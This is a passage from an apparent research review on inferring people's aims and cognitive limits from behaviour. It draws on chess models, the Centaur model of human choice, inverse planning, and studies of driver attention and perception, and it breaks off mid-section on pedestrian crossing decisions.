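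Shared errors need not be permanent if the people who know better supply more of the data. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, demonstrated both routes to better answers with simulated experts who wrote about fictional facts. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a language model trained on their texts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. But people outside a field often have the same misconceptions, so a vote among them fails. The model can still do well if experts write mostly about what they know. For two experts a and b, this requires

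E[(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)] > 0,

where r is the quality of an expert's answers on a topic, g is the probability that a text on that topic comes from that expert, and E is the average over topics. Driving data might have this property by accident. Most recorded trips on ice come from cold places, where drivers have learned to look out for it, so a model trained on all drivers might handle ice better than the average driver from southern California.

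### What can be read from inside the model

When Maia-2 predicts that a beginner will leave a queen undefended, its internal states may or may not contain the fact that the queen is under attack. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Playing Dumb* on more than a million positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder at its lowest rating setting and the best move at higher settings. They used *linear probes*, simple classifiers for detecting a particular fact in a network's internal activity.

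The probes tested for 172 chess concepts that a program can check from the board, such as threats to particular pieces. Their average accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed between the lowest and highest rating settings. Probes trained at one setting also worked at the others. When Maia-2 imitates a beginner, it still encodes the threat that the beginner's move ignores.

An earlier result from Tang and colleagues seems to conflict with this. Probes could read Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position more accurately when Maia-2 was given a higher rating, but their accuracy on simple facts, such as whether the player could capture the opponent's queen, did not depend on the rating. Both findings could hold if the model retains facts about the current board at every rating but has a less accurate representation of who is winning at low ones. The evaluation is closer than those simple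 facts to what one would need to recognise a mistake. Jiao and colleagues propose extending their tests to concepts that depend on several future moves.

To find where computation takes place in Maia-3's eight layers, Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, switched off each of the model's 128 attention heads, the components that combine information from different squares, and measured how much the score of a given move changed. As the rating setting rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth of the heads that mattered increased by 0.5 to 0.9 layers for moves that attack the king and queen at once, and by 0.2 to 0.3 layers for outright blunders. So depth reflects the rating setting and does not separate good moves from bad ones.

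Both Maia-2 and Maia-3 receive the rating as an input, so traces of it inside them are not surprising. Zhang and colleagues' networks are a better test because they received only the moves and results of games. A map of their internal states grouped positions by who was likely to win and reflected who was playing. This suggests that information about a player can emerge from prediction alone. But none of these studies found an internal signal that marks a move as a mistake.

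Even a clear signal of that kind would describe the model, not necessarily the person. Jiao and colleagues note that a simulated student can make a beginner's errors while retaining an expert's knowledge. Similarly, a network that predicts the ice driver's crossing may encode the ice, but we still wouldn't know whether the driver saw it.

### Getting better moves from the same model

The simplest way to get better play from Maia-2 is to enter a higher rating. In the positions that Jiao and colleagues selected, this switches its move from a blunder to the best move without altering the network's weights. In this sense, Maia-2 uses the difference between weak and strong play when the rating changes.

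Jiao and colleagues also asked whether the network's internal states at low settings contain enough information to choose the better move. They retrained only Maia-2's last layer, which converts the internal state into a choice of move, and did so separately for each of 71 concepts.

| Intervention | Best move chosen at ratings below 1200 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4% |
| Amplifying randomly chosen internal features | 16.3% |
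| Amplifying features related to the concept | 42.7% |
| New last layer, trained only on states from the highest rating setting | 80.0% |
| New last layer, trained on states from all rating settings | 82.8% |

The better move was therefore available in the low-rated states, and a fairly small change was enough to recover it. The choice of positions helped, since Maia-2 already found the best move in all of them at higher rating settings. The new layers were also specialised, so they don't provide a general way to turn human play into good play. On positions that involved other concepts, they did worse on average than the original layer at all but the lowest ratings.

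In every successful case, information about what counts as good play came from outside the moves. The new layers learned from moves that a chess engine had confirmed as best. The rating setting works because ratings summarise wins and losses, which adds information about the aim of winning to the data. A driving log has no such number, so a model with a setting that runs from "careless" to "careful" would need somebody to score the drivers first, perhaps by their accidents. This scoring would already assume that drivers want to avoid accidents.

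### Centaur and the difference between prediction and theory

Outside chess, the most ambitious attempt to predict human choices is Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) made it by training an existing language model, Llama 3.1, on descriptions of psychological experiments in words, together with what every participant chose. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), the version published in *Nature*, reports that the data cover more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments.

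In 159 of the 160 experiments, Centaur predicted the choices of participants not in its training data better than existing cognitive models did. It also predicted choices well when Binz and colleagues changed a task's story or structure, and in some entirely new kinds of task. Binz and colleagues regard it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

Critics accept that Centaur predicts behaviour well but dispute what this shows. *Centaur: A model without a theory* values the collection of experiments but rejects the theoretical claim. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur includes no proposed mechanisms of thought, and that the same method would work on almost any data with statistical regularities, whether or not a mind produced them. The paper calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system that thinks and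 one that does not can get the same score if we compare only their outputs.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on four tasks after removing the instructions or replacing them with an order to choose option "J" every time. A model that followed the instructions should have stopped resembling the participants. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human*, Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the cognitive models in all four tasks. It was probably relying on patterns in the sequence of choices, such as people's tendency to repeat earlier choices.

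Another failure, described in a news report in Science (2025), matters more for learning human limits. Critics found that Centaur could recall far more digits than a person can and respond with superhuman reaction times. If it had learned that people have limited memory, it should have applied that limit to a new memory task. It seems instead to have learned what people's choices look like in the kinds of experiment it was trained on.

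The critics can also go too far. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) object to dismissing language models as "just" next-word predictors without saying which capacity they lack. Wulff also helped develop Centaur. The objection is fair, but the digit test does identify something specific, which is that the model lacks a limitation that people have.

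### Combining a hand-written rule with a network

A good predictor is useful to a theorist even if it explains nothing, because it shows how much regularity in the data a theory has yet to capture. *Predictive and Interpretable* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to build *hybrid models*, in which a neural network replaces one part of a traditional cognitive model at a time. This keeps the role of each part clear, unlike Shah and colleagues' approach of learning a whole planner together with the rewards.

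They used data from 965 people who chose 150 times between four slot machines whose payouts slowly changed. The traditional model assigns each machine a value v and updates it after a reward r:

new v = v + α × (r − v)

The noisy-rationality formula then turns the values into choices. The best fit to the data had α = 0.77 and β = 7.05. If all four machines start at 0.5 and one pays 0.9, its value rises to 0.5 + 0.77 × 0.4 ≈ 0.81, and the model predicts a roughly 75% chance that the person will choose it again.

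Eckstein and colleagues first let a network learn the update rule from people's choices. For machines that already had a high value, the learned rule closely resembled the hand-written one, except that differences among very low rewards, or among very high ones, mattered less. Machines with a low value kept a low value whatever the reward. The fit improved further when the network could also use the other machines' values, and when the model included a second component that depended on past choices but not on rewards. The best hybrids predicted choices about as well as a network with no built-in structure.

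Unlike Centaur's predictions alone, these results show where people depart from the simple rule, but they don't show whether each departure is a flaw. Choosing a machine regardless of its past rewards may be a habit, or it may be a sensible way to check whether its payout has changed. Eckstein and colleagues also warn that the odd treatment of low-value machines could come from participants who were not paying attention. Those participants may have learned badly, or they may not have cared about the points.

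### Do language models expect people to be rational?

A language model can learn from a great deal of text about people and still have an unrealistic idea of their errors. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models such as GPT-4o to simulate and to predict choices from a large set of human decisions. In both cases, the answers were closer to *expected value theory* than to what people had done. This theory predicts that people choose the option with the highest average payoff. For example, they would prefer a 55% chance of $100, worth $55 on average, to a certain $50, although plenty of people would take the $50.

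In a second test, Liu and colleagues compared the conclusions that models and people draw from someone else's choices. The conclusions agreed closely, because people also tend to assume that others act rationally. A developer who checked a model's judgements against those of human observers would therefore miss this error. For example, the model and the observers might both conclude that the ice driver had accepted the risk.

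These models are now old, and most newer studies instead test how language models make their own choices. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that language models' decisions mostly fit expected utility, which is closely related to expected value. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering choose more rationally than those that don't. These results don't show how the models would predict people's choices, since a good chess player can also predict a beginner's move. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) warns that even when models and people make the same choices, they may arrive at them differently.

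Whether a model shows human biases also depends on the task. Bini and Jin (2026) gave many language models experiments designed by psychologists and economists to reveal these biases. In tasks about preferences, larger and more advanced models answered more like people, while in tasks about beliefs they often gave the rational answer. Asking the models to make rational decisions reduced their biases.

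That last result is the best evidence outside chess that a model can use the difference between a biased choice and a better one when asked to. But language models were probably trained on many explanations of these biases and why they count as errors, so they did not have to learn the difference from behaviour alone.

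## Can limits be recovered when their form is specified in advance?

Researchers can often recover a person's limits from behaviour if they decide beforehand which limits are possible and how each one would affect the person's actions. Their usual method, *inverse planning*, starts from a *generative model*, a recipe for producing behaviour in which the aim and the limit are separate parameters. For the ice driver, one parameter could be how much the driver likes ice and another how often the driver fails to notice it. Given a value for each, the model predicts how probable every action is. Bayes' rule then works backwards from the recorded actions:

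P(aim, limit | actions) ∝ P(actions | aim, limit) × P(aim, limit)

The system estimates the aim and the limit together. Its prior assigns zero probability to any combination of the two that nobody thought to include.

### Three hypotheses about the ice driver

Suppose warning signs mark some of the icy patches on a driver's route, and the log records which ones. Under hypothesis H1, the driver wants to avoid ice but crosses the patches they fail to notice, which are 70% of unmarked patches and 5% of marked ones. Under H2, the driver likes ice and crosses 70% of patches, whether marked or not.

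Runs past unmarked ice leave the odds between the two hypotheses unchanged, because both make the same prediction there. Marked ice separates them quickly. If we treat the runs as independent, each time the driver goes round marked ice multiplies the odds in favour of H1 by 0.95/0.3, or about 3.2. Each crossing divides them by 0.7/0.05, or 14. With one crossing in ten runs, the evidence favours H1 by

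(0.05 × 0.95⁹) / (0.7 × 0.3⁹) ≈ 2,300 to 1.

Someone who had thought H2 a hundred times more likely at the start would now favour H1 by 23 to 1.

A third hypothesis, H3, is that the driver likes ice only when it is unmarked, perhaps because a sign spoils the surprise. This driver crosses unmarked ice 70% of the time and marked ice 5% of the time, the same rates as under H1. Every possible log therefore has the same probability under H3 as under H1, so more driving data cannot change the odds between them. If all three hypotheses start out equally likely, H1 and H3 each have a probability of almost 50% after the ten runs.

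The figure of 2,300 to 1 is evidence against H2 only. To conclude that the driver overlooks ice, we also have to reject H3 in advance. That seems reasonable, since few people's taste for ice can depend on road signs, but this is general knowledge about people and does not come from the log. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that some rival hypothesis of this kind always exists.

The signs were useful because they changed what the driver could see. H1 and H2 both assume that the signs did not also change the driver's aim, and several of the studies below depend on a similar assumption.

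### False beliefs and temptation

Evans and colleagues modelled a person with five adjustable properties: how much the person values each outcome, what they believe about the world, how steeply they discount the future, whether they foresee the effects of this discounting, and how randomly they act. The discounting is hyperbolic, as in the example of Alice's deadline.

The model was tested on short walks through a small simulated town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. In one walk, a person passes the nearer donut shop, heads for the café, and then goes into the other donut shop on the way. A rational person who knew the town would have gone to the nearer branch if they wanted a donut, or continued to the café if they wanted to eat there.

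If the model assumes that the person knows the town, it infers that they either acted very randomly or gave in to a temptation they did not foresee. In the second case, they must value the café more than the donut, or they would not have set out for it, but not so much more that they would have resisted the donut. A single odd walk therefore sets both a lower and an upper limit on the preference. If the model allows for false beliefs, another possible explanation is that the person may not have known the nearer shop was open.

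In another test, the same person eats at a donut shop twice and at the café once. A model that doesn't allow for time-inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability to a preference for the café, because the person took a detour to get there, which looks like an attempt to avoid temptation.

The walks were invented, so Evans and colleagues had no real person's aims to check the model's conclusions against. They compared them with the conclusions of human observers instead. Of 50 people who saw the three walks, 27 (54%) thought that the walker preferred the café. This small majority could easily be chance, but the result does suggest that many people do more than count visits.

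The other two experiments are more convincing. In one, 120 people saw a walker choose the café twice, then rated explanations of a later walk. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the other, 71 different people wrote their own explanations without seeing any earlier choices, and few of these explanations fell outside the categories the model could represent. Without that history, both people's explanations and the model's results favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation.

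However, human observers are a questionable standard. Liu and colleagues found that people tend to assume others act more rationally than they really do, so a model could agree with observers and still be wrong about the person. Evans and colleagues considered a better standard a priority for later work.

### Choices that depend on the other options

*Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) applied this approach to thousands of real choices to study a bias that noisy rationality cannot produce. Suppose that 70% of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, and that both trips include free coffee. Hardly anyone should want a third option of the same London trip without the coffee, but adding it can increase the share of people who choose London with coffee, for example to 40%.

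Under noisy rationality, the probability of choosing an option is exp(β × value) divided by the sum of that term over all the options. Adding a third option increases the sum, so London's share has to fall. A system that assumes this formula has to explain the increase in London's share as a change in how much people like London.

De Peuter and colleagues start from *computational rationality*, the theory that people choose as well as they can with imprecise mental calculations. In their model, a person has only a rough estimate of each option's value, and also compares the options one attribute at a time, such as price or coffee, with occasional mistakes. The person then chooses the option that looks best given both kinds of evidence. London with coffee clearly beats London without it, so a person who is unsure what either city is worth has some reason to rate London with coffee more highly.

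The researchers specified these limits and assumed that a person's preferences are a weighted sum of the attributes. They used the choices to infer the weights, the imprecision of the estimates and the rate of wrong comparisons. Exact inference would have taken too much computation, so they trained two neural networks to approximate it.

They also tested a more flexible model, the Linear Context Logit, which includes no theory of why the other options matter and learns from the data how they shift the weights. A combined model adds this flexibility to computational rationality. In the table below, the first four rows show each model's total prediction error on choices not used to train it, where lower is better. The last row shows each model's agreement with separate rankings, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical).

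| Data | Noisy rationality | Linear Context Logit | Computational rationality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Rental properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |
| Agreement with rankings of districts | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.622 | 0.525 |

The combined model predicts modestly better than noisy rationality on three of the data sets, with 4% to 6% lower error. On the car data set, the Linear Context Logit did best. De Peuter and colleagues suspect they had too few examples of car choices to train their networks properly.

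The last row concerns the voting-district study, in which participants judged which of two districts was more compact and small groups also ranked larger sets of districts. The weights inferred from the paired choices should reproduce those rankings. Weights inferred with computational rationality put about 81% of the pairs in the same order as the rankings did, compared with 64% for the Linear Context Logit and 58% for noisy rationality. Yet the Linear Context Logit predicted new choices between districts better than computational rationality did. Shah and colleagues' mazes also showed better prediction alongside worse inference of the aim. Adding flexibility to computational rationality improved its predictions but seems to have made the inferred weights slightly worse, although the difference in the weights may be due to chance.

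This is some of the best evidence that modelling a limit can improve what we infer about an aim, but it comes from only six sets of rankings. De Peuter and colleagues also knew much of the aim beforehand, because participants were told to judge compactness. They only had to infer how much weight people gave to each of six geometric measures of it. To get weights that agreed with the rankings, they had to favour certain values of the limits in advance, based on their understanding of the model.

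### Mistaken beliefs about what an action will do

People can be wrong about what will happen next, as when a driver sees ice but misjudges the grip. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) estimate such mistakes by assuming that people act almost optimally given their beliefs about how the world works. These beliefs replace the true transition probabilities in the Bellman equation. As in Shah and colleagues' known-rewards method, the researchers start with tasks in which they know the person's aim, and look for the beliefs that best explain the actions. They then keep those beliefs fixed and infer what the person wants in new tasks.

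Behaviour on a single known task is not enough to identify what a person believes their actions do. If a driver only ever goes to the office, we could explain any steering by supposing the driver believes every turn of the wheel leads to the office. That belief could not also explain trips to the shop, so data on several destinations rule it out. Reddy and colleagues also tried requiring that each outcome the person expects be one that some available action could really produce.

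In a simulated grid, Reddy and colleagues inferred rewards accurately this way, but not when they assumed correct beliefs. Estimating the beliefs and rewards at the same time worked better than guessing but much worse than learning the beliefs first. They see this as support for Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis.

They then tested 12 people on Lunar Lander with nine different landing sites. The players' aim was known because the game tells them to land between two flags. The researchers estimated the game physics under which the players' actions would have made the most sense, and found that people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. They used this result to build an assistant that infers from each key press where the player expects the spacecraft to go, then takes whatever action will move it there. With this help, the players landed successfully more often and crashed less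 often. Their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

Nobody measured the players' beliefs, so the assistant's success is only indirect evidence about them. The assistant also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which would help players who understood the physics perfectly but had slow reactions. Reddy and colleagues mention another possibility, that people know how the world works but plan with a simplified model because planning with the full one is too demanding. The difference would matter for teaching people to drive, because a lesson about tyre grip could correct a false belief but would not improve anyone's planning.

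### Limits on thinking time

Noisy rationality ignores how hard the best action is to find. Jacob and colleagues illustrate the problem with a walker in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one, but settles for the blue star when the way to the orange one is hard to work out. They give each person an *inference budget*, the number of steps for which the person runs a planning procedure before acting:

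P(action) = Σ P(budget) × P(action | aim, budget), summed over all budgets

Running the planner separately for every budget would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use *anytime algorithms*, which improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. One long run therefore also produces the answers for all shorter budgets.

Jacob and colleagues first simulated walkers who looked between 1 and 20 moves ahead, and gave the system the exact search procedure. The system had to infer how far ahead each walker looked (its budget) and how much the walkers valued each of five exits. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the walkers' next moves, compared with 20% for noisy rationality. They attribute the remaining errors to the inferred exit values, so in this test the budgets were easier to recover than the values.

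The results for real people are less dramatic. In 948 games, one player saw three colours and described one of them so that a partner could pick it out. The budget was the number of times the speaker reasoned about how the listener would interpret the words. The weakest pairs seemed to use colour names literally, while stronger pairs sometimes took the other colours into account. But the model hardly improved on noisy rationality at identifying the colour the speaker meant. When it estimated budgets by skill, it was right 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for noisy rationality. When it estimated them by the difficulty of the colours, it did slightly worse than noisy rationality, at 82.7% compared with 83.5%.

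For chess, Jacob and colleagues assumed that everyone wanted to win. They first used about 6 million moves to learn how people evaluate positions, then estimated the budgets from a smaller set of about 75,000. This may be why a limited search worked here, even though depth-limited versions of Stockfish had imitated weak players poorly. The model predicted 44.2% of moves correctly, beating models that varied a different search setting by less than one percentage point.

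The inferred budgets increased with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. The time allowed is the most persuasive of these checks because it is a known limit on how long people can think. But players may also care more about slow games than fast ones, in which case some of the extra thinking reflects their preferences.

Kim and colleagues' newer model lets the planning depth vary with the situation. Measures based on the inferred depth correlated with participants' self-reported anxiety and impulsivity on psychological questionnaires. This suggests that the measures reflect something real about the participants, but anxious pedestrians may both plan differently and want safety more than others do.

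Methods that specify a planning limit can be applied at large scale. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a study of 110 million Google Maps trips as the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning they know of. The study's method improved the quality of route recommendations by 16% to 24%. According to Kim and colleagues, a version that planned only ten steps ahead predicted routes at least as well as one that planned without limit. The researchers fixed that horizon for all travellers rather than inferring it.

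### Telling poor vision from reluctance to move

Laboratory studies of movement can check an inferred limit against a separate measurement of the same limit. Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, reanalysed an experiment in which three people followed a blurred, randomly moving target with a computer mouse. Someone who lags behind the target may see it poorly, or may find it tiring to keep moving. The model assumes that at each moment the person tries to minimise

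(distance from the target)² + c × (size of the movement)²,

where c is the cost of effort. Straub and Rothkopf knew the target's path and the instruction to follow it. They inferred c, how precisely each person saw the target, how variable their hand movements were and how they expected the target to move. Two of the three people seemed to expect the target to keep some of its speed from one moment to the next, although its steps were independent.

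In simulations, models that left out effort and unsteady hands overestimated perceptual noise, because nothing else in them could account for the lag. The three participants had also taken a conventional vision test with the same targets, which measured their perceptual noise independently of how they moved the mouse. At all but the lowest contrast, the full model's estimate was on average 2.39 times the conventional one, compared with 3.46 times for a model of perception alone.

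The article originally reported factors of 1.20 and 1.73. In *Correction*, Straub and Rothkopf (2024) explain that their code multiplied by √2 where it should have divided. The full model is still closer to the conventional measure, but an error of 139% is much harder to dismiss than one of 20%. Some of the error may come from the tests, since conventional vision tests also disagree with one another. At the lowest contrast, the factor was 4.40 even for the full model. Straub and Rothkopf suggest that people may have given up following a target they could still see, in which case a loss of motivation would have appeared in the model as poor eyesight.

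False beliefs can also be hard to distinguish from a stronger dislike of some errors than others. Someone who keeps throwing a ball short of the target may expect targets to be closer than they are, or may mind overshooting more than undershooting. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, simulated such people and found that a stronger dislike of overshooting could compensate for a weaker belief that targets are close, and vice versa. Their estimates improved when they supplied the true value of either the belief or the dislike.

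They also found that varying how clearly a person sees the target can separate belief from cost when neither is known. People rely more on their expectations when they see the target poorly, but the cost of a movement stays the same. In a simulation with a cost of effort, 45 trials at each of two levels of visibility gave good estimates of both belief and cost. With 90 trials at a single level, the estimates were less certain and harder to separate. The warning signs in the ice example work in the same way and have the same weak point. Here, the equivalent of H3 would be a person whose reluctance to move changes with visibility.

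Straub and colleagues then applied their method to people throwing bean bags, sliding a virtual puck and pressing on a handle with a specified force. One bean-bag thrower threw too far at near targets and not far enough at distant ones. According to the fitted model, this happened because the thrower expected a distance close to the true average, which is plausible. For the participant they examined in the force task, the inferred expectation depended heavily on the assumed cost function. They did not separately measure what any participant expected.

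How well someone sees may be partly a choice. Economists use the term *rational inattention* for the idea that people gather information only as long as it seems worth the effort. A driver may not look for ice because searching every stretch of road is tiring. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives methods for estimating both what such a person values and how much effort it takes them to gather information.

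### When the real limit is missing from the list

If a model leaves out the limit that caused a behaviour, it may attribute the behaviour to a goal the agent doesn't have. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* with a simulated walker in a partly dark room. The walker has to reach a target but can judge its position accurately only near a light, so it goes to the light before heading to the target. An observer who overlooked this limit might conclude that reaching the light was one of the walker's goals.

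The researchers gave their model one parameter for how poorly the walker saw in the dark and another for how much it liked light. From 100 simulated walks, the model correctly inferred that the walker had poor vision and hardly liked light at all. A standard method without the vision parameter also located the target, but inferred that the walker wanted to be in the bright part of the room. Such a method might also infer that a driver likes main roads when the driver takes one because its lighting makes ice visible.

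Listing every imaginable limit is not a solution either, because Straub and colleagues warn that with more parameters, more combinations will fit the same behaviour. Their method also needs a mathematical description of each limit. They expect the method to become inaccurate when a person is torn between two quite different beliefs, such as that the ice is in the left lane or that it is in the right lane.

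Sometimes the data show that the list of hypotheses is incomplete. Suppose the driver crosses marked ice on 300 of 1,000 runs. H1 predicts about 50 crossings and H2 about 700, so neither can be right. But a system that only compared the two would favour H1 by nearly 4 million to 1, because Bayes' rule ranks the listed hypotheses without testing whether any of them fits. Similarly, in the tracking experiment, a statistical comparison gave Straub and Rothkopf's full model more than 98% of the weight among the four they tried for each of the three people, even though its estimates of perceptual noise were more than double the conventional ones. It is therefore worth checking whether the winning model can reproduce the behaviour at all. For example, Banerjee and colleagues found a driving scene in which no bonus for ice could make a fully attentive driver behave like an inattentive one.

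This check will not catch every omission. A driver might see the signs and want to avoid the ice, but be unable to plan a way round in time and so cross it on six of ten runs. If H1 and H2 are the only hypotheses, the evidence favours a liking for ice by about 75,000 to 1. H2 also passes the check, since it predicts seven crossings. Adding the correct explanation, with a 60% chance of crossing, would not decide between it and H2, because the ten runs favour it by only 1.25 to 1. Moving the signs further from the ice would be more informative, because a slow planner would then have time to go round, while a driver who likes ice would have no reason to change.

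## What can driving data reveal about a driver's limits?

Driving data can reveal some of a driver's limits if researchers already know what the driver is trying to do. The evidence comes mostly from simulated drivers and experiments in which people face staged hazards, plus a few recorded crashes. Ordinary driving logs are harder to interpret because they rarely record where the driver was looking, how tired they were or why they were making the trip.

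Banerjee and colleagues, whose simulated road supplied the ice example, made the most direct attempt to estimate what a driver tends to overlook. They specified each driver's aim and inferred the limit, the reverse of what Chan and colleagues did in their merging simulation.

### Planning with only part of the road in view

The model extends *value-guided construal*, a theory that the cognitive scientist Mark Ho and colleagues proposed in 2022. A *construal* is a simplified picture of a situation that includes only some of its objects. The driver chooses a construal C, works out the best plan π_C for a road with only those objects, and then follows π_C on the real road.

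Each construal has a *value of representation*:

VOR(s, C) = V(s, π_C) − |C|

V(s, π_C) is the expected total reward from following the plan on the real road, starting in state s, and |C| is the number of objects in the construal. Each object therefore subtracts one point for mental effort. Suppose someone is overtaking a car on a highway, with another car in the passing lane and a third parked at the roadside. Leaving out the car in the passing lane could lead to a crash, while including the parked car would subtract a point without improving the plan. The best construal therefore contains only the two moving cars.

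Drivers also have habits of attention that may not suit the road they are on, such as the southern Californian's habit of ignoring ice. Banerjee and colleagues give each type of object k a *bias weight* λ_k, which is positive if the driver tends to notice such objects and negative if the driver tends to ignore them. The probability of choosing a construal is

P(C | s, λ) ∝ exp(VOR(s, C) + Σ λ_k × n_k(C)),

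where n_k(C) is the number of objects of type k in the construal.

Noticing the patch of ice between two parked cars leads the driver to take the detour, which is worth about 75 points more than going straight. The effort of noticing it subtracts one point, leaving a gain of about 74. If the driver has noticed the cars, the odds of also noticing the ice are e^(74 + λ_ice) to 1, where λ_ice is the driver's ice weight. Such a driver practically always notices the ice if the weight is −10, notices it half the time if the weight is −74, and practically never notices it if the weight is −100.

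Ice between traffic cones is less dangerous because hitting a cone loses the driver only 10 points. With a slip probability of 0.4, noticing this ice is worth about 4 points, so the driver with a weight of −10 overlooks it about 99.9% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the same pattern on a road with two ice patches. A driver with a weight of −10 crosses the first patch and avoids the second, while a driver with a weight of −100 crosses both and risks hitting parked cars.

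The theory assumes that attention to an object depends on how useful it would be to notice it, but judging that seems to require already knowing about the object. Experience might explain how people manage this, since drivers learn which kinds of places to check more closely. A driver in their first northern winter has not yet learned where to look for ice, and the model can represent that inexperience only through a large negative weight.

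### Recovering what simulated drivers ignore

A log shows the driver's actions but not the construal behind them. To estimate the bias weights, Banerjee and colleagues therefore add up the probability of the actions under every possible construal:

P(trip | λ) = Σ P(C | s₁, λ) × P(a₁ | s₁, C) × … × P(a_T | s_T, C), summed over all construals C

The researchers look for the weights that make the recorded trips most probable. Their formula assumes the driver chooses a construal in the first state, s₁, and keeps it for the whole trip.

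Banerjee and colleagues ran their first experiment on the simulated road described earlier, which they call DrivingWorld. They created 1,000 simulated drivers, with weights for ice, cones and parked cars drawn at random between −50 and 50. They recorded 125 trips by each driver, five on each of 25 roads, and estimated all three weights together. The method recovered the weights for ice and cones well over a range of values, but was less accurate for parked cars.

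The reason is that noticing a parked car is worth so many points that the driver does it despite the bias. Suppose it is worth 75 points. A driver with a weight of −50 would overlook the car less than once in ten billion trips. A driver with a weight of +50 would overlook it even less often, so the two drivers' logs would look the same.

A bias hidden in this way does no harm on the recorded roads, but it could on others. If noticing a parked car were worth only 30 points, the driver with a weight of −50 would nearly always overlook it. Nobody could predict this from a log recorded only on roads where parked cars were more dangerous.

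### Why a liking for ice did not fit

Banerjee and colleagues then asked whether inverse reinforcement learning could explain an inattentive driver's behaviour as a liking for ice. They generated 100 trips by a driver with an ice weight of −10 on a road with two ice patches between cones. The driver crossed the two patches about equally often.

They fitted a simulated driver to these trips, one who sees everything and has the same aims, plus a possible bonus for driving on ice. The bonus could differ for ice between cones, and the fit could also adjust the driver's random error and how much the driver discounted later rewards. Even so, the best-fitting driver crossed the first patch and largely avoided the second. It also moved more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

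This is probably because a bonus changes what a driver wants but not what the driver expects. A driver who overlooks the ice sees two equally good stretches of road, while one who likes ice still expects to slip and has to consider where a slip on each patch would lead.

This result does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. A reward function tailored to every location and move could still reproduce the trips, but Banerjee and colleagues considered only reward functions with a few adjustable numbers. They also looked for a scene in which a liking for ice would fail to explain the driving, so we can't infer how often a real driver's inattention would be this easy to distinguish from a preference.

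### Simulated drivers in recorded traffic

The third experiment used scenes from the Open Motion Dataset, a collection of traffic recordings from the self-driving car company Waymo. Banerjee and colleagues picked ten scenes in which one vehicle had to interact closely with others, for instance by merging onto a highway. They replaced that vehicle with a simulated driver and had the others follow their recorded paths.

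The study used a neural network that had already learned to drive in the simulator, because calculating a separate optimal plan for every construal would have taken too long. All but one of the other vehicles were hidden from the network. In one highway scene, it drove almost normally when only the slower vehicle ahead was visible. When only a vehicle behind was visible, it drove straight towards its goal and crashed.

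The bias weights in this experiment concerned three features of the vehicle that the driver noticed:

- how far it was from the driver's direction of travel
- how much its heading differed from the driver's
- whether it was approaching or moving away

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers with different weights and recorded 12 minutes of driving for each, made up of 80 nine-second trajectories, eight in every scene. The method reliably recovered the weights from these data. Tests with between 1.5 and 75 minutes of driving suggested that about 12 minutes was enough.

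A real driver would probably have to be observed for much longer, because most driving involves fewer interactions than the selected scenes and nobody meets exactly the same traffic eight times. Real drivers also watch more than one vehicle and notice new things while driving.

All three experiments used simulated drivers, so none inferred a real person's limits. The simulated drivers also chose what to notice by the same rule that the inference assumed. Banerjee and colleagues listed the possible biases in advance and supplied all the rewards except the bonus for ice in the second experiment. They describe tests on human behaviour as an important next step.

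Knowing the rewards matters because a driver's aims affect what is worth noticing. On the road with the parked cars, a driver who loses 100 points in a crash overlooks the ice half the time if the ice weight is −74. For a driver who doesn't mind the crash itself and only regrets not arriving, noticing the ice is worth 40 points less, so a weight of −34 produces the same behaviour. Trips on other roads might tell these two drivers apart, but Banerjee and colleagues did not test this.

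### Poor eyesight or dislike of approaching cars?

Researchers have compared limits and aims in real road users, though mostly in experiments. In *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) studied 20 people who stood at a virtual zebra crossing and pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. Cars approached at 25 or 50 km/h and were about 2.3, 4.6 or 6.9 seconds away when they appeared. Some cars kept their speed and others braked to a stop.

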